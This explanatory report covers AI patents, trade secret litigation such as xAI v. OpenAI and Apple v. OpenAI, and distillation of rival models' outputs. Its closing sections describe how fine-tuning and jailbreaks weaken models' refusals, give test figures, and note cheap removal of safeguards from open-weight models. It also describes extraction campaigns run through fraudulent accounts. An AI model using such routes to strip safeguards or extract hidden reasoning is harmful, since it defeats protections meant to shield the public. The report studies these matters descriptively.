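A court might deny an injunction even to a rival developer if its patent covered one technique among thousands in a model. In Apple's dispute with Samsung over smartphones, the Federal Circuit required some connection between the patented feature and customers' decisions to buy. Customers do not see a training method, so the patent owner would have to show that the method made the defendant's model noticeably better or cheaper. If the patent covered a safety method, the defendant could also argue that removing it would harm the public.

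Collision Communications, a non-practising patent owner, won $445 million from Samsung over wireless patents and then asked for an injunction on one of them. FindLaw's *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* reproduces the May 2026 ruling. The judge found that Collision had suffered irreparable harm, partly because it had lost the chance to have its design adopted in Samsung's phones, and that money would not be adequate compensation. He also rejected any suggestion that Samsung was too large to face an injunction. But he refused to grant one because Collision had not identified any particular hardship it would suffer without it, or shown that it would not harm the public.

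Collision had also undermined its own case by contradicting itself. At trial, it argued for high damages on the grounds that Samsung had no adequate alternative to the patented technology. To win the injunction, it then argued that Samsung could easily avoid the patent. Owners of AI patents face the same problem, because the more indispensable a method is, the more harm an order to stop using it would do.

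The US government wants injunctions to be easier to obtain. In a filing that appears to come from the Collision case, the Justice Department argued that when a patent is hard to value, that difficulty can help a non-practising owner show irreparable harm. It did not ask the court to presume such harm in every case. Mullin (2026), in *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, objects on behalf of EFF that a patent on one feature of a phone should not let its owner threaten the whole product line. The objection applies at least as strongly to a model that combines thousands of techniques.

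The law has changed little so far. In August 2026 the Federal Circuit held in *Socket Solutions v. Import Global* that courts may not presume irreparable harm when a patent owner seeks a preliminary injunction, which takes effect before trial, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Over Claim Construction Errors* (2026). The same court may soon address permanent injunctions, because Collision has appealed its defeat, according to Law360's *Federal Circuit Told Injunction Against Samsung Is Warranted*. The RESTORE Act, a bill, would make courts presume that a patent owner who wins deserves an injunction unless the infringer shows otherwise, according to Fenwick's *Reassessing Irreparable Harm*.

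Supporters of such changes say that weak remedies discourage invention. Helmers and Love tested this on American start-ups founded between 2002 and 2005. They compared medical technology and software companies, which they expected the *eBay* ruling to affect most, with start-ups in other fields. According to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Helmers and Love on Injunctions and Venture Capital* (2026), they found no increase in closures and no slowdown in staff growth. Some of these companies became less likely to obtain a first round of venture capital, while others raised larger sums. These mixed results give little support to the claim that start-ups need stronger injunctions.

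Europe may be a greater danger to AI developers. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, can make orders covering many EU countries at once. It grants injunctions almost automatically, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe* (2026). Fusco and Sterzi also studied suits filed in five European countries between 2010 and 2019, before that court opened. Only 32.8% of claimant-defendant pairs were companies in the same main industry. Patent owners in Europe may therefore often use injunctions to extract payment from companies in other industries, not to protect themselves from competitors. An owner who could expect only royalties in Texas might use a European patent to threaten a developer's sales across much of the EU.

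### Do patents slow later invention?

Patents can also exclude rivals without a lawsuit, if researchers avoid a field for fear of being sued. This effect is hard to measure because valuable inventions attract both patents and further research. Economists have worked around this problem in other industries, but their results conflict.

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied how invalidating a patent affects later invention, which they measured by how often new patents cited the old one. They used rulings by the Federal Circuit, which assigns judges to cases at random. Some judges invalidate patents more often than others, so whether the court invalidated a patent depended partly on the draw of judges, which is unrelated to the patent's value. Invalidation raised citations by about 50% on average. The effect was concentrated in computers and communications,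 electronics and medical instruments, and it came entirely from small companies building on patents that large companies had lost.

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?*, used two methods and found with both that patents on human genes had no important effect on later work. They measured that work by counting scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests involving each gene. First, they compared genes named in successful patent applications with genes named in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, which makes the grant of a patent partly a matter of luck.

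Both findings can be true. Galasso and Schankerman studied patents litigated all the way to appeal, which are unusually valuable and strongly enforced. Sampat and Williams studied ordinary applications, most of which never led to a dispute. Galasso and Schankerman also counted patent citations, which miss research that nobody patents, while Sampat and Williams counted papers and trials, which include much of it.

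AI resembles Galasso and Schankerman's setting in three important ways: it is a field of computing, a product may draw on many owners' patents, and large companies hold most of the relevant patents. But the rulings they studied date from 1983 to 2008. Most came before *eBay*, when courts nearly always granted an injunction for infringement of a valid patent, and all came before *Alice*. American patents are weaker now, so the 50% figure probably overstates how much they block today.

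AI currently looks more like the situation in the gene study, since companies hold many patents but rarely enforce them. Google's Transformer patent is one example. As long as enforcement stays rare, patents probably do little to slow AI research. If a large owner began to sue small developers, Galasso and Schankerman's results would be the better guide, at least to the direction of the effect on research.

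Genetics also offers evidence about control by contract. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public genome project reached them and sold access to the data under contracts that restricted its use. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found 20 to 30% less later research and product development on those genes than on comparable genes that had always been public. Celera's contracts restricted access to the information itself, whereas a patent application makes it public. AI companies keep far more of their methods and data confidential than they patent, so Celera may be the closer parallel.

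## Do trade secrets preserve a lead?

Celera's advantage ended when the public genome project sequenced the same genes, at most two years after Celera did. Similarly, a secret AI method gives its owner a lead only until rivals discover it themselves or learn it from someone who knows it. The evidence suggests that such leads often last months rather than years, and that lawsuits do little to prolong them.

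### How secrets leak

Rivals who want to match a secret training method must pay for the experiments that lead to it, and much of that money is spent on experiments that fail. If the leader spent $50 million on failed training runs before one worked, a rival starting from nothing may have to spend a similar sum.

Knowledge spreads despite trade secrecy. Researchers publish papers, and when they change employers they take a sense of which approaches are worth trying. Rivals who read the same literature and work on the same problems often reach the same answer. Employees and hackers sometimes steal files, and competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs.

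Trade secret law cannot stop most of these leaks because most are lawful. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month a rival has a 5% chance of discovering a method independently, a 4% chance of picking it up from the general know-how of people it hires, a 2% chance of reading it in a paper and a 1% chance of obtaining it by theft. The secret then has roughly a 12% chance of getting out each month, so it lasts about eight months on average. If courts could prevent all theft, it would last about nine months.

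### What a plaintiff must prove

Companies usually sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. The plaintiff must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means (*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden).

Frontier developers can usually document their precautions, such as confidentiality agreements and restricted access to code, but identifying the secret is harder. Courts increasingly require a complaint to describe the secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond, so a company can't just claim everything inside its model. It must separate what only it knows from what the field knows, which is hard because much of an AI laboratory's knowledge comes from published research.

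A recent appeal ruling favours defendants on the burden of proof. A jury awarded Comet Technologies $40 million against XP Power after being told that XP had to prove that the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

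Proving that the defendant used the secret is harder still. When a salesperson leaves with a customer list and the new employer starts calling those customers, it is easy to infer that the employer is using the list. There is rarely such a clear sign in a trained model, and even its developers cannot fully explain how it produces its answers. The best evidence would be in the defendant's code, experiment logs and internal messages. As in a patent case, the plaintiff can normally demand those only if its complaint is plausible enough to reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records.

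Plaintiffs in other software cases have relied on indirect evidence. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where WeRide's code would have needed it. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. Autodesk, a design software company, brought a case in which the rival product had the same peculiar bugs as Autodesk's.

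Beck Reed Riden suggests that AI companies look for similar signs, including patent applications that resemble the stolen material. But leading developers release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. A copied bug would be stronger evidence, but a training idea, unlike code, can be copied without any bugs.

### xAI v. OpenAI

The best-known test of these rules came from xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot. Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all for OpenAI. In August xAI sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that it had orchestrated the departures to obtain confidential information.

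The claimed secrets included Grok's source code, training methods and safety-tuning procedures, as well as xAI's data centre design and supplier prices.

xAI's allegations against its former staff varied widely, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI said that Li had uploaded its entire code base to a personal cloud account. It accused another engineer of copying files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting where Musk discussed future plans. Another former employee allegedly tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. Two of those named had simply changed jobs, and xAI did not allege that they took anything.

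OpenAI answered that Li never worked there because it had withdrawn his job offer, and that the other engineer had deleted the files before joining. Li denies wrongdoing.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. She accepted that xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant, and the complaint described no misconduct by OpenAI. Two of the employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they allegedly took files. Lin did not think this was enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged theft. She reasoned that if it were, a company could be liable whenever it hired someone who had taken files from a previous job.

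xAI's early success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. In September 2025 it had obtained a temporary order barring him from any role at OpenAI until it confirmed that he no longer had its information. Since he never started work there, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used what he took.

xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, on the ground that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had argued that it could not have evidence of inducement before discovery. That is a real difficulty for honest plaintiffs, but a looser rule would let a company search a competitor's records on the strength of a few resignations.

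The revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time permanently. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026), the complaint at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the federal statute.

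On 13 July xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The same day, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees. Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued xAI had sued to discourage employees from joining a rival, not to protect real secrets. Most courts award fees only if the claim had no reasonable basis and the plaintiff had an improper motive, so OpenAI cannot win them merely because the case failed. No decision on the appeal or the fees is publicly known as of early December 2026.

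The rulings leave individual employees far more exposed than the companies that hire them. The day before xAI sued Li, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room and seized phones and computers, according to his court filings. Federal prosecutors told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. To convict someone of trade secret theft, prosecutors must prove, among other things, that the person intended the information to benefit someone other than its owner, but they need not prove that a competitor ever used it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count.

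### Apple v. OpenAI

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer. Apple alleges that they conspired to extract confidential information about product design, manufacturing, components, testing and suppliers from former Apple employees to help OpenAI build consumer devices. OpenAI denies this and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. Hundreds of Apple employees have moved to OpenAI. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the paper on copyright in model weights, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that such hiring is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if it was using documents those employees took.

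Apple has made more progress than xAI did. Before seeking an injunction, it asked OpenAI to stop obtaining or using Apple's information, to preserve evidence, and to allow searches of devices and company systems. OpenAI agreed to everything except the searches, according to 9to5Mac. On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", as Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reported.

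At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's secrets, but called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository holding them a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to have the contents of 14 employees' devices copied, as reported by Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

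OpenAI has also accused Apple of benefiting from a leak. It alleges that an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and then returned to Apple sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts, and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence of this. The trial will not begin before July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

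A victory for Apple would not show that an AI developer could win a case over a training method. Apple's claims concern physical products, which leave more visible evidence because engineers can take a finished device apart and compare its components with a stolen drawing. Apple sued individuals as well as OpenAI, so its case does not have to rest entirely on the company's conduct.

An order not to use the secrets would also do OpenAI little harm if, as it says, it does not need them. The burden of searches and document demands is more certain, and a company bears it even if it did nothing wrong.

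### California's rule on departing staff

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, refuses to enforce almost all non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor. Its courts have also rejected the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which some other states accept. Under this theory, a former employer can sue on the grounds that a similar new job will inevitably lead the employee to use its secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeal court reasoned that the theory would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. Lin's insistence on evidence of OpenAI's own conduct is consistent with this approach.

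Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, because engineers carried knowledge from one company to the next. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found partial support for this argument. Computer industry workers changed employers more often in California than in clusters elsewhere, but Californians in other industries did not. The law may therefore permit mobility without being enough to cause it.

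Changes in state law provide stronger evidence. Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when a broader reform repealed its ban. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that Michigan inventors then moved between companies less often than inventors in comparable states. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined many such changes and found that a typical increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16 to 19% over ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention here, since a company that can keep its staff may patent less and keep more secret.

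Some evidence also favors non-competes. Conti (2014), in *Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?*, found that companies took on riskier research where courts enforced such agreements more strictly. None of these studies covers frontier AI, where companies have invested heavily in research despite California's rule against non-competes. On balance, the studies suggest that the rule shortens how long secrets last but does not obviously harm invention.

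Trade secret suits may partly replace non-competes where those are unavailable. Even a weak suit can make engineers hesitate to leave and smaller companies hesitate to hire them.

### How long secret methods stay exclusive

Secrets leaked quickly even in older industries. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American companies and found that within about a year, rivals generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

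Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest recent example in AI. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024. It did not publish the training method and, partly for competitive reasons, hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Secrecy may have given OpenAI a lead of little more than four months, though DeepSeek could have started work before OpenAI previewed o1. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs. If so, DeepSeek did not develop R1 entirely independently.

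Broader measurements also show short gaps. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. This estimate compares performance on tests, not knowledge of methods. The gap in methods could be longer, because a rival can reach the same score with different methods and a leader may keep its strongest models unreleased.

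### Do secrets entrench the leaders?

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, treat trade secrets as a barrier to market entry, but ask whether other barriers matter more. A new developer also needs computing power, data and skilled staff. Well-funded rivals have caught up quickly, which suggests that secrecy alone does not keep them out. DeepSeek and xAI, for example, both had large numbers of chips and experienced researchers.

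Secrecy hurts smaller entrants more, because they need extra computing to repeat experiments that others already know will fail. Repeating $50 million of failed experiments would take 1% of a $5 billion research budget, but half the money of a start-up with $100 million. The start-up could instead hire someone who already knows what does not work, but the leading companies can outbid it. Secrecy therefore probably entrenches the leading companies as a group more than it protects any one of them from the others.

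This repetition is wasteful for society as well. If five companies each spend $50 million to learn that the same approach fails, $200 million of that buys nothing new. The case for secrecy is that the first company might not have run the experiments if competitors could read the results at once. A lead of a few months can be worth a lot in a market this large, so even secrets that eventually leak may be enough to reward the research.

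Secrecy may also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. If a training method makes a model much better at designing weapons or breaking into computers, a delay of several months gives governments and other developers time to prepare. But the delay comes mainly from security and from how hard the method is to rediscover. Trade secret law contributes less, because the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a foreign government's hackers.

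## Can a company stop rivals from training on its model's outputs?

A competitor can learn from a company's model by becoming a customer, saving the model's answers and training another model on them. This technique, called distillation, weakens the protection that secrecy gives, because the competitor gains some of the model's abilities without seeing the weights or the training method. The developer can close accounts it catches doing this, but it has little legal recourse against a company abroad.

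### How distillation works

In 2015 Google researchers described distillation as a way to make small models nearly as good as large ones. Suppose a large "teacher" model gives a picture a 90% chance of showing a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a car. The researchers train a smaller "student" model to give the same probabilities. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the label "dog" alone, because they also indicate that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

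Commercial chatbots usually give customers only text, so a competitor trains its own model to produce similar text in reply to the same questions. It can also have the chatbot write practice tasks or grade its own model's attempts. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

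Training on a fairly small number of another model's answers can change a model's behaviour. In 2023 Stanford researchers paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples and used them to turn a small Meta model into Alpaca, which followed instructions well. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that such models copied ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning seems to transfer better. DeepSeek trained several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples made with its own R1, and one of them outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. This helps explain why OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its models.

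Distillation supplies a competitor with part of its training data but cannot copy a whole model. The competitor still needs chips, engineers and a model to train.

### What US developers and officials allege

In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Jensen testified to a House subcommittee, in *Protecting Our Edge*, that Microsoft researchers had reportedly noticed unusual data extraction in late 2024 through OpenAI accounts they believed were linked to DeepSeek.

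Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The company counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

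The US government then took up the accusations. In July 2026, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained its K3 model on Anthropic's Fable, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

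The public evidence is hard to check. Anthropic relied on account data and network addresses that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI announced in September that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

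The dates in the agencies' advisory are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after that period, and after the original R1 and V3. DeepSeek later updated its models, which may explain part of the error. The error does not refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

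China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms for it, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot had not yet responded when Park (2026) reported Kratsios's accusation in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. DeepSeek answered the earlier accusation in the peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though R1's base model had probably been trained on AI-written text from the web.

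### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but that this was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She gave at least as much weight to other causes, legitimate and illegitimate. Chinese researchers are inventive, and Chinese companies may also gain from hacking and insiders, which can yield things that distillation cannot. For example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing files that were largely about AI chips.

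The agencies disagree with Toner and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows how much the companies wanted the outputs, not how much their models improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the Chinese developers could do. The agencies may have secret evidence that settles the matter, but the public evidence better supports Toner's view.

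The amounts of data also suggest that training on rivals' outputs plays a limited role. Even 16 million exchanges are a tiny fraction of the trillions of words used in the first stage of training a frontier model. But they could matter much more in the later stages, which teach reasoning and coding with far fewer examples. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges equal almost a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used for its small models.

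Toner concluded that measures aimed only at distillation could do harm if they took resources from countering other threats, such as the use of American models for cyberattacks, or made American products harder to use. She also warned companies not to use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding safety information. The public and the government most need to know the results of risk tests, the goals that developers train their models to pursue and the reasons developers think their precautions are sufficient, and little of this information would help a rival build a model.

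### Terms of service and copyright

The most obvious legal claim is breach of the terms of service. The developer must prove that the defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss, and each of these is difficult to prove. For example, if an intermediary opened the account, the contract is with the intermediary, and the developer needs evidence connecting that intermediary to the company that trained the model.

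The loss is also hard to prove because the developer has usually been paid. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $480,000. The real injury is competition from the resulting model, but to recover damages for that, the developer would have to show how many customers it lost because of the distilled data rather than the rival's own work.

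Courts may also hold that copyright law overrides such terms, as they did when Genius sued Google over song lyrics. In 2024 a federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to the social network X, which had sued a company for collecting its users' public posts. A chatbot's answers to a customer are not public in the same way, so an AI developer would have a somewhat better argument.

A developer could bring a copyright claim without relying on a contract. But it would have to show that it owns a copyright in the outputs, which is doubtful because no human wrote them, and that the rival copied protected expression. OpenAI made its own claim even harder by assigning any rights in outputs to its customers, in terms that took effect in December 2024. The same terms forbade customers to use those outputs to develop competing models. A copyright claim would also weaken developers' defence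 against the authors and publishers who are suing them.

### Trade secrets and computer access

Trade secret law offers a stronger claim in some cases. The statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, which could cover accounts opened under false names. Identifying a secret is harder, because a developer can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to a customer. Reverse engineering is also lawful.

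A dispute over insurance quotes shows how a developer might use trade secret law against a rival that collects its outputs. Compulife, a software company, let the public get quotes online one at a time. Its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that collecting so many could be misappropriation, even though each quote was public, because enough quotes together could reproduce part of a secret database. The court upheld a finding of liability in 2024.

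An AI developer could argue that millions of its model's answers reveal something it kept secret. Toner suggests that distillation might count as misappropriation if it lets a competitor recreate the developer's training data. Hidden reasoning is probably a better candidate for a trade secret, because the developer deliberately withholds it from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes it as an internal record that, if extracted, can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. A general skill, such as coding, is much harder to describe as a secret.

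The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-access law, forbids using a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by searching a database for a corrupt purpose, because he was entitled to use that database. By the same logic, a customer with a valid account who misuses a model's outputs probably does not violate it either. A developer has a better case if it has expressly banned a company and the company returns. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled for Facebook against a company that kept using its site after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The developer must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, but investigating a large campaign of misuse would easily cost more than that.

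A win in an American court is worth little if the defendant has no money or business in the United States. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML won over $800 million from Xtal, a Silicon Valley start-up that had stolen its secrets, but according to Jensen, a Chinese company linked to Xtal still received official support in China. Motorola did better against the Chinese radio maker Hytera. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that US trade secret law covered Hytera's foreign sales, partly because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A Chinese AI company with American customers might be similarly exposed, but only if the developer can prove that it took a secret.

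### Export controls and the bills in Congress

The US government can act against foreign companies without winning a lawsuit. Its main tool is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. As of mid-October 2026, the department had not added any company to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

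Zhipu's experience suggests that listing a company would not by itself stop distillation. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (2026) notes that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, was already on the list for other reasons. Yet the security agencies allege that it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The list restricts what American companies may supply, but a developer can refuse a listed customer only if it recognises them.

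Export controls on chips are a less direct way to limit distillation. Anthropic argues that they help because a company needs advanced chips to train on a model's outputs. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic has also cited distillation in calling for tighter controls. The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Jensen thinks export controls have largely failed because Chinese companies obtain restricted chips through intermediaries.

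The most far-reaching bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in April. It would make the State Department publish a list of foreign "model extraction attackers". Officials would have to vote on whether to add newly identified attackers to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. The government could infer a company's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of its queries, so it would need less direct evidence than a plaintiff does in court. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. It will lapse if Congress does not enact it before the session ends in January 2027.

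The bill defines an attack very broadly. The definition includes extracting a model's capabilities to "improve another AI model" in breach of the owner's terms, and it applies to any foreign person, not only to companies in China or Russia. A Canadian university that broke a developer's terms while training a small research model could fall within it. The sanctions are optional, so the government would probably leave such a university alone, but private companies would decide through their terms what counts as an attack.

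A narrower bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the government's standards institute to write voluntary guidance on defending against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the institute would first have to distinguish an attack from ordinary sharing between open models. The bill would help developers defend themselves but not give them a new right to sue.

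### Should terms forbid competing models?

The argument for banning competing models is based on the cost of research. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, says other countries can follow American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending. He offered no evidence for this figure, but the concern is sound. If a company spends $1 billion on a new capability and a rival can reproduce it for $100 million, the rival can charge less, and the first company may never recover its costs. Fewer companies would then pay for the research.

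The ban also restricts lawful competition. A general-purpose model competes with almost every other AI product, so it is unclear what customers may build. A company that uses Claude to label data for its own customer service model could breach the ban without intending to copy anything. If every leading developer imposes the same ban, a start-up cannot avoid it by changing suppliers.

Compliance with bans on training on a model's outputs is also uneven. American start-ups and universities have reason to comply because developers can easily sue them or close their accounts, while the Chinese companies in these disputes have allegedly ignored the same terms. An American start-up barred from training on Claude's answers can instead download a Chinese model that, if the accusations are true, was trained on them. The ban therefore probably burdens small American competitors more than the companies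 it is meant to stop.

Restrictions on training on a model's outputs can also hinder independent safety research. Researchers may want to train a small model on a chatbot's answers to study how bad behaviour spreads, or to build a detector for harmful text. Toner says the industry largely accepts academic distillation if it does not lead to a commercial competitor. But that acceptance is informal, and a company can withdraw it from a researcher who embarrasses the company. An explicit exception for research would protect researchers better, and it would do developers little harm if it excluded commercial use.

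Technical defences against distillation can also distort safety testing. The security agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Safety testers also send large numbers of similar questions, so a developer might mistake them for distillers. The testers would then unknowingly measure altered answers. Developers could avoid this by registering testers in advance.

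### Do safeguards survive distillation?

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but gives no test results. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the developer's servers, and distillation does not copy those. Refusals are part of the model's own behaviour, so a distilled model can learn them, but only if its training data include them. A competitor that wants to copy a model's coding ability has little reason to collect refusals.

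Training on another model's answers can weaken safeguards the student model already has. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a Meta chat model that almost never gave harmful answers. After the researchers trained it on the Alpaca examples, which contain ordinary answers from an OpenAI model, it gave harmful answers to about 16% of harmful requests.

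Tests of DeepSeek's models are consistent with weak safeguards but do not show that distillation caused this weakness. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training, and a developer that distils can add its own safeguards.

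A model's refusals limit what another model can learn directly from its outputs. If Claude will not explain how to make a weapon, its answers will not contain the instructions. General skills are harder to withhold, because the reasoning used to fix a software bug also helps to exploit one.

Whether safeguards survive distillation matters less for open-weight models, because users can remove them afterwards. The House committees estimate that removing them from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. According to the committees, an American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

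## Does control of training data favour large companies?

Most of a developer's training data is text, images and code that other people created, and only a small part is answers copied from a rival's model. Copyright covers much of the material that other people created. If developers need permission to use it, large companies can pay licence fees that a small entrant cannot. They may also own or buy data that nobody else is allowed to use.

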